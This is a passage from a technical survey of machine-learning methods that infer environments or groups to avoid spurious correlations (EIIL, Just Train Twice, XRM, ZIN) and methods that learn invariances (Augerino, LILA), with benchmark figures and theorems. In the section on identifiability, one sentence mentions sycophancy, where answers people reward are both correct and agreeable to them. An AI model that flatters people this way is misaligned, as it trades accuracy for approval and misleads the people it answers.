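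Creager and colleagues also applied EIIL to CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. The nuisance feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as Muslims or women. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with human group labels, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Because the training set has about 269,000 comments, they replaced the gradual search with a shortcut that sorts comments into bands by the reference model's confidence and then divides each band by label. On this dataset, the resulting environments were the comments the reference model classified correctly and those it got wrong.

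### Giving the mistakes more weight

If the inferred environments amount to right and wrong answers, the search over probabilities may be unnecessary. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) leaves it out. The method trains a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats each of these examples many times and includes every other example once. Across Waterbirds, the celebrity portraits, CivilComments and the language dataset MultiNLI, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training. That closed 75% of the gap to group DRO with human labels, though average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

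Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains the two networks side by side. A modified loss makes the first network concentrate on examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its bias. The weight of each example in training the second network is

*W* = (loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network).

Suppose the second network gives every correct label a probability of 50%. If the biased network gives an example's correct label a probability of only 5%, that example has a weight of 0.81. If it gives the correct label 99%, the weight is 0.01. The second network's training therefore gives much more weight to examples that the biased network gets wrong.

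When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, this method raised accuracy on unbiased images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had access to the colour labels, reached 59.7%. The method's advantage over ordinary training shrank to about eight points when colour matched the digit in 95% of the training images.

Unlike IRM, neither method checks whether any feature has a stable relation to the label. Both assume that the examples the first network gets wrong are the conflicting ones, so they would give just as much weight to a mislabeled image or an unusually blurry photo of a bird.

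### When one split is not enough

Even a reliable record of the environments can be too coarse. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs that also vary in background (water or grass) and in the photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In both environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. But Irma signed 90% of the cat pictures in the first environment and only 10% in the second. Comparing the environments shows that the signature is unreliable, but the background looks as stable as the animal. An algorithm would discover that the background can change too only if it divided each environment further, separating the 90% of pictures with the animal's usual background from the 10% with the other one.

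Their method alternates between the two tasks. It first clusters the data so that the relation between features and label differs as much as possible between clusters. It then selects the features whose relation to the label is stable across these clusters, and uses only the remaining features in the next round of clustering. As it identifies the stable features more accurately, the clusters should differ more clearly in how the unstable features relate to the label.

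In a simulated regression task with ten variables, 95% of the training data came from one environment and 5% from another. The average test error was 0.510 for ordinary training and 0.507 for EIIL. One round of the proposed method reduced the error to 0.488, and repeated rounds reduced it to 0.449, slightly better than the 0.456 that IRM achieved when given the true environments. Creager and colleagues had also tried alternating the two stages of EIIL, but found no benefit.

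The method selects among the columns of a table, so it does not apply directly to photographs, where no single pixel represents the background. A later version that uses kernel methods can handle images but needs a lot of computation for large datasets or models. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the clusters with a neural network that has one output per environment. Each example is assigned to the environment whose output best predicts its label, and training alternates between this network and an IRM model.

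Huang and colleagues' training objective also requires each environment to have a similar mix of labels. This rules out the degenerate solution of putting all the waterbirds in one environment and all the landbirds in the other. That split violates the invariance condition as badly as possible, because the label is then always the same within an environment, whatever the features. But it makes the bird look as unstable as the background.

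### Group labels used for tuning

Methods that infer environments do not need group labels for the training data, but many use group labels on other data to choose their settings. Just Train Twice requires choosing how many passes the first network makes over the training data and how many times to copy each example it misclassifies. If the first network trains for too long, it makes no mistakes and there is nothing to copy, but if it stops too early, it also misclassifies many ordinary examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose both numbers by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a smaller set of examples kept out of training, which had to be labeled by group. They found these labels essential. Creager and colleagues likewise tuned EIIL on CivilComments by worst-group validation accuracy.

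Choosing models by their average accuracy on equally biased data instead would favour those that use the background, as it favours those that use colour on Coloured MNIST. Pezeshki and colleagues collected published worst-group accuracies under both conditions.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | Celebrity portraits, tuned with group labels | Celebrity portraits, tuned without |
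|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
| EIIL | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |

Ordinary training without group labels scored 66.4% on Waterbirds and 54.3% on the portraits in their own runs. All three methods therefore did worse than ordinary training on the portraits when they didn't have access to the labels. The numbers come from different experiments, so small gaps mean little, but a drop of 24 to 36 points is far larger than the usual variation between baselines.

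Pezeshki and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of discovering environments. A small set of examples with group labels can also be used more directly, by retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on a balanced selection of them. Garg and colleagues list that approach at 92.1% on Waterbirds, above Just Train Twice with the same kind of labels.

### Twin networks

Pezeshki and colleagues designed Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) to work without group labels at any stage. It addresses two weaknesses of ordinary reference models, which memorize the conflicting examples and are often not biased enough. An ordinary network on Waterbirds classifies more than half of the smallest group correctly, so splitting the data by its mistakes would put conflicting images in both environments.

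XRM first splits the training data randomly in half and trains one of two twin networks on each half. Each example is therefore new to one twin, which cannot have memorized it. If that twin misclassifies the example, the example probably breaks whatever rule the twin has learned.

The second part of the algorithm makes the twins more biased. Whenever a twin misclassifies an example from the other half, XRM may replace the label of that example with the twin's wrong answer, and the other twin then trains on the changed label. The probability of a change is

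(*p* − 1/*k*) · *k*/(*k* − 1),

where *p* is the twin's confidence in its answer and *k* is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2*p* − 1. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence changes the label nine times out of ten, one given with 60% confidence does so once in five times, and a pure guess never does. For example, suppose one twin has learned to go by the background and confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The other twin will then probably train on that image with the label "landbird", which strengthens its own reliance on the background. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber. Ideally, the labels end up describing the backgrounds instead of the birds.

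XRM chooses the twins' settings by counting how many labels differ from the originals at the end of training and keeping the pair with the most changes. On Waterbirds, this count predicted the final model's worst-group accuracy well. Almost all the changed labels belonged to the two groups of conflicting images. The count levelled off during training, so it mattered little when training stopped.

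Finally, XRM compares the twins' predictions with the original labels. It puts every example that at least one twin misclassifies into one environment and the rest into the other, and it splits the validation set in the same way. Each combination of environment and label is an inferred group, and a method such as group DRO can use these groups for training and for choosing its settings.

The following table compares group DRO with no group labels beyond the class labels, with human labels, and with the labels from XRM.

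| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| Celebrity portraits | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImagenetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |

On the first four datasets, XRM matches the human labels almost exactly on average. The large difference on Coloured MNIST comes more from group DRO than from the quality of the human labels. In the given environments, colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so a method that optimises for the worst environment will still rely on colour. IRM can work with these environments because it uses changes in the relation between colour and label. Group DRO needs an environment in which colour fails, which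 XRM provides.

The inferred groups are less dependable with other training methods. Discarding examples until all groups are the same size scored 71.1% on CivilComments with human groups, but 44.6% with groups from XRM. Pezeshki and colleagues also tried XRM on five DomainBed datasets, combined with CORAL, a method that aligns the statistics of features across environments. On four of them, average accuracy was within about a point of that with human environments. On the fifth, DomainNet, it was 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for ordinary training and 42.0% with human environments.

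XRM's twin networks together take about as long to train as one ordinary network. A method called BAM also works without group labels for tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues list it at 89.1% on Waterbirds, a point above XRM, though its average over the first four datasets in the table is slightly lower (79.8% against 80.4%).

### Group discovery in 2026

Most of these methods rely on mistakes a model makes early in training or on held-out data. Kumar found a signal in networks that have finished training and classify the training data almost perfectly. Such a network handles most images with a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but has to memorize each image that conflicts with the rule. Kumar expected memorized answers to be more fragile and tested this by blurring every training image in Waterbirds. The blur changed the network's answer for about 70% of the conflicting images, but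 only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

Because conflicting images are rare, they still made up only 169 of the 462 images whose classification changed. The other 293 were false alarms, which did limited harm because their main effect is to give ordinary images too much weight. Kumar combined the result of the blur test with the labels to form four groups and retrained the network with equal numbers of images from each. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups.

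The test needs only two predictions per image and no stopping time, but the evidence so far is one run on one dataset with one strength of blur. The blur suits Waterbirds because it removes fine detail and leaves coarse structure and colour, so a lake remains recognizable while the shape of a beak may not. A nuisance feature made of fine detail, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures, might need a different disturbance, and choosing one would require knowing something about the feature.

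Garg and colleagues build the groups into the model. They train a network to predict the class, then divide each class into an "easy" branch for the training images it classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. In the next round, the network learns to tell all four branches apart, and the branch with the highest score determines the predicted class. The process can continue for a third round. They choose the settings and when to stop by sorting the validation images by predicted branch and checking the lowest accuracy among these groups, which requires no group labels.

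On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.0%, about the same as with XRM. A person can also see the groups by inspecting the branches. In maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction, the easy waterbird branch responded mainly to the lake and the hard one to the bird's body. For blond hair, the easy branch responded to the lower face and the hard one to the hair.

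The results were weaker elsewhere. On a five-class version of Coloured MNIST, the method scored 72.9%, while an older approach that clusters a network's internal features scored 76.4%. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mostly next to benign lesions, the hard branch contained only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch, and overall performance was almost the same as with ordinary training. Garg and colleagues note that their method fails to isolate a rare group if the group's features are easy to learn, because the first network then classifies its members correctly and they end up in the easy branch.

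## Can invariances be discovered without any outside information?

Invariances generally cannot be discovered without outside information. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that pooled data alone are not enough to determine which features are stable and which are spurious. Environment inference succeeds only with an assumption or extra information.

### Two explanations for the same data

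Lin and colleagues use numbers from Coloured MNIST. Suppose an algorithm sees the shape, colour and label of every pooled image, but not the environment it came from. Two quite different processes could have produced the images:

- **Shape is stable.** The shape determines the label, with an error rate of 25% in both environments. The label then determines the colour, which agrees with it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second.
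- **Colour is stable.** The colour determines the label, with an error rate of 15% in both environments. The label then determines the shape, which agrees with it 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

In both cases the errors in shape and colour are independent, so multiplying the rates gives the share of images of each kind. For example, when shape is stable, both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the images in the first environment.

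| Which features agree with the label | Both | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape stable, first environment | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| Shape stable, second environment | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| **Shape stable, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| Colour stable, first environment | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
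| Colour stable, second environment | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| **Colour stable, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

The pooled rows are identical, so the four numbers fit both explanations equally well, and more images would only make the estimates more precise. Someone who knows which environment each image came from can tell the explanations apart, because the reliability of colour changes between environments in one case and the reliability of shape changes in the other.

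The general theorem covers any data in which the label depends on invariant features plus independent noise, and the input combines those features with spurious ones without losing information. For any such data, a different division of the features, which counts something spurious as invariant, produces exactly the same pooled distribution.

The proof constructs the second explanation by reversing the order of events. In the example, we first draw a colour, then a label according to how often each label occurs with that colour in the pooled data, and finally a shape according to how often each shape occurs with that colour and label. The result has the original distribution, because P(colour) · P(label | colour) · P(shape | label, colour) is the joint probability of all three, but colour is now a cause of the label.

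The theorem counts only the direct causes of the label as invariant, and it allows any dependence between features and label, however contrived. Methods that rule out some explanations in advance may therefore still work. The same ambiguity arises with sycophancy, when the answers that people reward are both correct and agreeable to them.

### The mirror image of Coloured MNIST

Lin and colleagues also turned the second explanation into a real dataset, MCOLOR. Its pooled training data match those of Coloured MNIST, but colour is the feature the model should use. In the test data, shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time, as colour does in Coloured MNIST.

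| Test accuracy (%) | Coloured MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the given environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL infers environments from the errors of a reference model. That model relies on colour in both datasets, so EIIL always treats colour as the nuisance, and it does well on the first dataset but very badly on the second. Only IRM, which was given the environments, does well on both.

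The first three methods cannot distinguish the two datasets, so each should learn the same model from both, and the scores fit this well. Suppose a model predicts the label that shape and colour both indicate when they agree, and follows shape in a share *q* of the cases where they conflict. Its expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65*q* on Coloured MNIST and 0.85 − 0.75*q* on MCOLOR. EIIL's two scores correspond to *q* values of 0.88 and 0.90, and both scores for ordinary training correspond to 0.07. Raising *q* improves one score and lowers the other, so no model of this kind can score above about 45% on both.

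In a broader test, Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM, their method based on twin networks, and then group DRO. They varied both which feature was stable and which was the better predictor in the pooled data. The first two rows of the table have identical pooled data, and so do the last two.

| Stable feature | Better predictor in pooled data | Ordinary training | XRM | Stable feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
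| Shape | Colour | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Colour | Colour | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Shape | Shape | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Colour | Shape | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

XRM beats ordinary training whenever shape is stable and loses to it whenever colour is stable, regardless of which predicts better. The direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their size. By the same arithmetic as before, ordinary training followed shape in about 40% of conflicts in the first row and in none in the second, so something besides the pooled data must have differed between the runs.

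The result depends on which feature the network learns faster, which here is colour. XRM assumes that the fast, easy feature is the nuisance, and Pezeshki and colleagues recommend it for problems where that is so. EIIL, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice make much the same assumption. It is reasonable for classifying birds, where the background is the nuisance, but not for sorting tomatoes by ripeness, where the model needs to use colour.

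Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that comes without environment labels. XRM separated planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes from less typical pictures of planes and deer. It seems to have discovered a nuisance feature, the background, but only a person who knows that the labels refer to planes and deer can recognize it as one.

### The same problem in graphs

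The ambiguity also arises in graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved a parallel result for graphs in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* In their simplest case, each graph consists of two pieces. One piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, and the other disagrees 10% of the time in the first and 30% in the second. When the environments are pooled, both pieces disagree with the label 20% of the time, and swapping their roles leaves the pooled data unchanged.

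Some methods try to avoid this problem by generating new environments. They estimate which piece of a graph is invariant, attach it to the rest of another graph, and keep the label that belongs to the supposedly invariant piece. Chen and colleagues show what happens if the estimate picks out the spurious piece instead. In one of their examples, the truly invariant piece agreed with the label 75% of the time in the original data, but only 50% in the generated graphs, which is no better than chance. The spurious piece still agrees 85% of the time, so the new data reinforce the original mistake.

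Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that would make discovery possible without side information. The first is that each spurious piece's relation to the label changes between at least two environments. The second is that the same piece is the stronger predictor in every environment, which rules out their own example, where the spurious piece is stronger in the first environment and weaker in the second.

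Chen and colleagues write that their second assumption also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but it appears not to. Colour is a better predictor than shape in all four environments of that example. When shape is stable, colour is 80% or 90% accurate and shape is 75% accurate. When colour is stable, colour is 85% accurate and shape is 80% or 70% accurate. Both explanations satisfy the assumption, so it does not rule out either one. In practice, the method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to changes of environment, because it compares the graphs that this model gets right with those it gets wrong. Someone therefore still has to make sure that the assistant has learned the spurious piece.

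### Side information such as time and place

Lin and colleagues' own solution is to use information that often comes with the data anyway, such as the time or location of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that turns this side information *z* into probabilities of belonging to each of *K* environments (two by default). As in IRM, Φ extracts features and *w* is a shared classifier. ZIN also fits a separate classifier *wₖ* for each environment. The objective is

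min over Φ, *w*, max over ρ, *w*₁…*w_K*: R(*w*, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(*w*, Φ) − Rₖ(*wₖ*, Φ)],

where R is the ordinary average loss and Rₖ is the same average with each example weighted by its probability of belonging to environment *k*. The bracket measures how much an environment would gain from having its own classifier. If the features have the same relation to the label everywhere, the gain is zero. The function ρ looks for the split that makes the total gain as large as possible, while Φ looks for features that leave nothing to gain under any split.

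Suppose the timestamps in Coloured MNIST separate the images in which colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time from those in which it does so 90% of the time. A shared classifier that uses colour has a loss of 0.423. Separate classifiers for the two groups have losses of 0.500 and 0.325, which average 0.413, so the penalty is the difference, 0.010. A classifier that uses shape has a loss of 0.562 and no penalty. The shape classifier therefore has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 14.

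Whether ZIN finds the right features depends on two conditions. H(Y | X) denotes the lowest loss any classifier can achieve when predicting the label Y from X.

1. **The side information must add nothing to the invariant features.** For every split ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v), where X_v stands for the invariant features and Z for the side information.
2. **The side information must expose every spurious feature.** For each spurious feature X_s, some split satisfies H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, for a constant C above zero.

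Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for a model that selects from a list of features. If the first condition fails, ZIN drops invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps spurious ones. They extend the positive result to linear mixtures of features, but give no guarantee for general nonlinear networks, such as those used on photographs.

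The first condition also rules out using the images and labels as side information. A split that depends on both, as EIIL's can, could separate the images by whether shape agrees with the label, which would make shape look unstable. Splitting by time works better because it can't separate the mislabeled images from the rest.

Testing the first condition would require knowing the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find. So a person has to judge from background knowledge whether the time or place could affect the label other than through those features. This is easier than listing every nuisance feature, but it still relies on outside information.

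In a simulation where the strength of a spurious correlation changed over time, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL. IRM, which was given the true environments, scored 85.5%. Lin and colleagues also predicted house prices, training on houses built up to 1950 and testing on newer ones. With the year of construction as side information, ZIN cut the average test error from 0.476 to 0.334. EIIL did slightly worse when it was also given the year, so the gain depends on how a method uses the information.

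Two other experiments show how much the choice of side information matters. In the first, the task was to recognize smiling in celebrity portraits, with gender as the nuisance feature. ZIN had access to attributes such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not to gender. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one attribute, no better than ordinary training, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender scored 75.0%.

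In the second, models classified land cover from satellite data and were tested in Africa after training on other continents. ZIN scored 66.1% with location and 62.5% with climate variables, against 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate variables to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps predict land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% without any side information, so relying on its assumption sometimes works on real data.

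### Why a few diverse environments can beat many similar ones

Identifiability is about what could be learned from unlimited data. With limited data, how much the environments differ also matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a number, γ. For each spurious feature, they take its average value among inputs with the same invariant features and find the largest gap in this average between any two environments. They then take the feature with the widest gap, average the squares of its gaps over the inputs, and take the square root to get γ. If only the averages of the spurious features shift, γ is the largest shift in any one feature.

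Zhou and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the environments differ only in how strongly the label influences the spurious features. If γ is zero in this model, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is roughly

*n** = *C* · *k*(*d* − *k*) / (|E| γ²),

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input, *k* the number of invariant dimensions, |E| the number of environments and *C* a constant that depends on the noise and other properties of the data. Well below *n** every method can fail badly, and well above it the error shrinks steadily as the data grow.

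The total number of examples is |E| times *n**, so it depends on γ but not on the number of environments. With one spurious feature, ten environments with a γ of 0.1 would need 25 times as much data in total as two environments with a γ of 0.5. γ is squared because sampling noise falls only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples.

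The formula assumes that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, so diversity in one feature does not make up for a lack of it in another. This requires at least one more environment than there are spurious directions. A dataset with ten independent nuisance features would need at least eleven environments, in line with the earlier result of Rosenfeld and colleagues for IRM. A few diverse environments are therefore enough only when there are few nuisance features, or when those features vary together.

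In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, the method found 20% of the invariant features when γ was 0.1 and all of them when γ was 0.6. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased the share found from 70% to 100%. The evidence from real images is weaker. For Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits, Zhou and colleagues created "high diversity" by removing a bias that the environments shared, which makes the task easier for any method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% for IRM, but also from 68% to 84% for ordinary training, which doesn't use environments.

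When records of the environments exist, you can estimate how diverse they are before training an invariant model. Compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, then check how much that correlation varies between environments. If the typical range is small, Zhou and colleagues advise collecting data under more varied conditions instead of collecting more data under the same conditions.

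### When the search itself is too hard

Finding the invariant features may take too much computation, even with diverse environments and plenty of data. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which a single invariant direction predicts the label and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it. An exhaustive search finds this direction, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Under a certain hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it even approximately.

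The construction starts with a prediction problem that is assumed to be hard, in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few out of very many features. Zhou and colleagues draw data from this problem separately for each environment and add one spurious feature, equal to the label times a number that differs between environments, plus noise. Two environments are enough. The spurious feature is easy to detect because its correlation with the label changes between environments. The only difficulty is finding the hidden combination, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because ordinary feature selection is hard, but it doesn't show that separating stable features from unstable ones is itself hard.

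The hardness assumption is unproved. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, in which someone takes a random graph, where each pair of points is connected with probability ½, and secretly connects every pair within a chosen group. The task is to find that group. In a graph with a million points, fully connected groups that arise by chance have only a few dozen members, so a hidden group of 200 could be found by checking every possible group. But the known fast algorithms only work when the group's size is on the order of the square root of the number of points, here about 1,000. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows directly from existing results based on planted clique. Without such a link, a proof that planted clique is hard would not be enough to establish their theorem.

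Several famous hardness assumptions were overturned in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another assumption and lists two more, about the problems 3SUM and APSP, that other researchers had disproved. These results concern the hardest inputs, whereas planted clique concerns random ones. The new 3-SAT algorithms are also slow, with a running time only slightly below exponential (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026).

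None of this provides a fast algorithm for planted clique. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues still relied on the problem's hardness for a new encryption scheme in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026), and noted that no known polynomial-time algorithm detects groups well below the square-root size. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) cites proofs that several restricted classes of algorithms fail at such sizes. Zhou and colleagues' assumption therefore also remains open, though the refutations show that long-standing assumptions of this kind can be wrong.

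Even if the assumption holds, it applies only to specially constructed problems. Zhou and colleagues describe several conditions under which fast methods succeed. One is that simple correlations with the label vary across environments for the spurious features but not for the invariant ones. They say Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits approximately meet this condition, and suggest that the subtler shifts in DomainBed may be harder.

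## Can a model learn which transformations to ignore?

When people augment training data by hand, they choose the transformations and set limits on each. Learned augmentation makes some of these choices during training. It suits symmetries that the training data already contain, but not invariances that the data contradict.

Ordinary training won't learn a wider range of rotation if the range is treated as one more parameter, because widening it never lowers the training loss. If a flexible network already classifies all its training photographs correctly, rotated copies only give it more images to get right, so the loss stays the same at best and otherwise rises. The invariance helps only on new photographs, which the training loss doesn't cover.

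One remedy is to judge augmentations by the loss on held-out data. Augerino adds a term to the training loss that rewards wide ranges of transformations. Bayesian methods replace the training loss with the marginal likelihood, which favours models that fit the observed data but could not have fitted just any data.

### Searching with held-out data

AutoAugment, introduced in 2018, uses reinforcement learning to search through combinations of image transformations. It trains a network with one combination, measures the network's performance on a validation set, and uses that score as the reward to guide its next choice. This takes a huge amount of computation, which Fast AutoAugment reduced by searching for transformations whose results resemble the original data. Later versions made the choice differentiable, so that gradient descent could replace much of the trial and error.

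Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* that a small validation set gives noisy results, which a search can overfit. The gains have also been modest. According to *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* by Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), several methods with computationally heavy searches or extra models fail to beat augmentations that a person fixed in advance.

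### A bonus for wide ranges

Augerino, the method that *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* proposes, needs no validation set. It trains the network's weights *w* together with a list of ranges θ:

minimize over *w* and θ: average of ℓ(*f_w*(*gx*), *y*) − λ‖θ‖²

Here *g* is a random transformation from within the ranges, *gx* is the transformed input, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared ranges. The first term is the ordinary loss on transformed inputs. The second term lowers the total loss as the ranges widen, and λ sets the size of this reduction. For images, θ has six entries, which control horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, two kinds of scaling, and shear. To classify a new image, the trained model averages its predictions for several transformed copies.

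For rotation alone, the algorithm draws a random number ε between −1 and 1 for each image and rotates the image by εθ. Because the angle is θ times a number, the algorithm can compute how a slightly larger θ would change the loss, and it adjusts θ by gradient descent like any other parameter.

Suppose the training set contains 9s, and also 6s that tilt by up to 45° either way. If θ starts at 10°, the augmented 6s tilt by up to 55° and still look like 6s. The loss is flat here, so only the bonus acts on θ, and θ grows. At 45°, the most tilted 6s lie on their sides. Beyond that, some of them look more like 9s, so the loss rises and its slope pushes θ back down. Training settles near 45°, where this push balances the bonus. Even a small λ should be enough to make θ grow through the flat region, because nothing opposes the bonus there.

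The researchers tested this with pictures of Mario and Iggy, two video-game characters. Each picture was tilted by up to 45° from either upright or upside down, and the model had to name the character and tell which way up it was. Augerino learned to add rotations of up to about 45°, whether training began with a range that was too narrow, too wide or about right.

The loss turns upward there because the two classes start to overlap. With up to 45° of extra rotation, the upright and upside-down pictures just reach the horizontal from opposite sides. With any more, the same picture can appear under both labels, so no network can classify them all correctly. If the original tilts are spread evenly, the error rate must be at least 2% for a range of ±60° and at least 12.5% for ±90°.

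The researchers also tested whether Augerino could avoid learning an invariance that would ruin the task. They rotated each portrait of 30 people from the Olivetti collection at random by up to 90° either way, and trained the model to predict the angle. Any further rotation would make the label wrong. The learned rotation range shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree. But the ranges for the other five transformations also shrank to almost nothing. Moving a face sideways does not change its angle, so Augerino may have failed to learn a harmless invariance as well as avoiding the harmful one.

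On the photographs of CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Augmentation | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.60 |
| Fixed (flips, crops and colour standardization) | 92.64 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 92.65 |
| Augerino, one transformed copy per image | 92.22 |
| Augerino, four transformed copies per image | 93.81 |

Augerino gained about three points over no augmentation but only about one over the fixed recipe. With a single copy of each image it fell slightly behind that recipe, so its lead seems to come from averaging several predictions. The benefit was larger for predicting an energy level of small molecules from the positions of their atoms, a task where standard image recipes don't help. The average error fell from 52.7 to 38.3 millielectronvolts, close to the 36.5 that the researchers got by choosing random rotations and shifts themselves.

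### The marginal likelihood

Bayesian methods need no bonus, because they measure a model differently. Ordinary training asks how well the best setting of the weights fits the data. The marginal likelihood averages the fit over all the settings that were plausible beforehand:

*p*(data | θ) = ∫ *p*(data | *w*, θ) *p*(*w*) d*w*

A toy example shows why the marginal likelihood favours invariance. Suppose a model labels one shape yes or no at each of four orientations. A flexible model allows all 16 label patterns and treats them as equally likely, while an invariant model allows only two equally likely patterns, all yes or all no. If the true labels are all yes, both models can fit them perfectly, so they can have the same training loss. But the flexible model gave this pattern a probability of 1/16 and the invariant model gave it 1/2, so the marginal likelihood is eight times higher for the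 invariant model. If one of the labels had been no, the invariant model would have given the pattern a probability of zero.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network, which may have millions of weights. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which examines only the neighbourhood of the trained weights *w**. It treats the fit as a bell-shaped peak and estimates the volume under it from its height and its width:

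log *p*(data | θ) ≈ log *p*(data | *w**, θ) + log *p*(*w**) − ½ log det(*H*/2π)

The first two terms give the height, much as an ordinary training loss does. *H* describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from *w**. A narrow peak gives *H* a large determinant, which lowers the score because the model fits the data only if the weights take very precise values. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so with a million weights it has a trillion entries. The researchers therefore approximate it one layer at a time and build each layer's part from two much smaller matrices. They can then follow the gradient of the whole expression with respect to θ while the network trains.

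On altered versions of MNIST, Immer and colleagues' method, LILA, recovered the amount of rotation, shifting or scaling they had built into the data. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a large network scored 85.2% without augmentation, 87.7% with Augerino and 92.0% with LILA. The comparison did not include standard hand-chosen augmentation, so it doesn't show whether LILA would beat it. The gains were greatest where data were scarce or the symmetry was strong. With only 1,000 training images, LILA improved accuracy by 22 percentage points over a network without augmentation, and Augerino improved it by 18. When the photographs were rotated to all angles, LILA matched the network without augmentation using a tenth of the data.

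They also raise two objections to Augerino. First, the choice of λ matters, although Augerino's inventors had called it largely unimportant. On partially rotated MNIST, the learned range depended on whether λ was 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and picking the right value may require the validation set that Augerino was supposed to make unnecessary. Second, the bonus depends on how the range is parameterized. If the parameter is 1/θ instead of θ, increasing it narrows the range, and Augerino learns the wrong invariance. The marginal likelihood is the same under both parameterizations, and LILA found the correct rotation range with each.

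LILA is slower than Augerino, and the accuracy of its approximation is hard to check. It can also find the wrong symmetry. On CIFAR-10 images of varying size, it sometimes learned to ignore shifts instead of scale, probably because it set horizontal and vertical scaling independently, while the images were scaled in both directions at once.

### Separate ranges for each class or image

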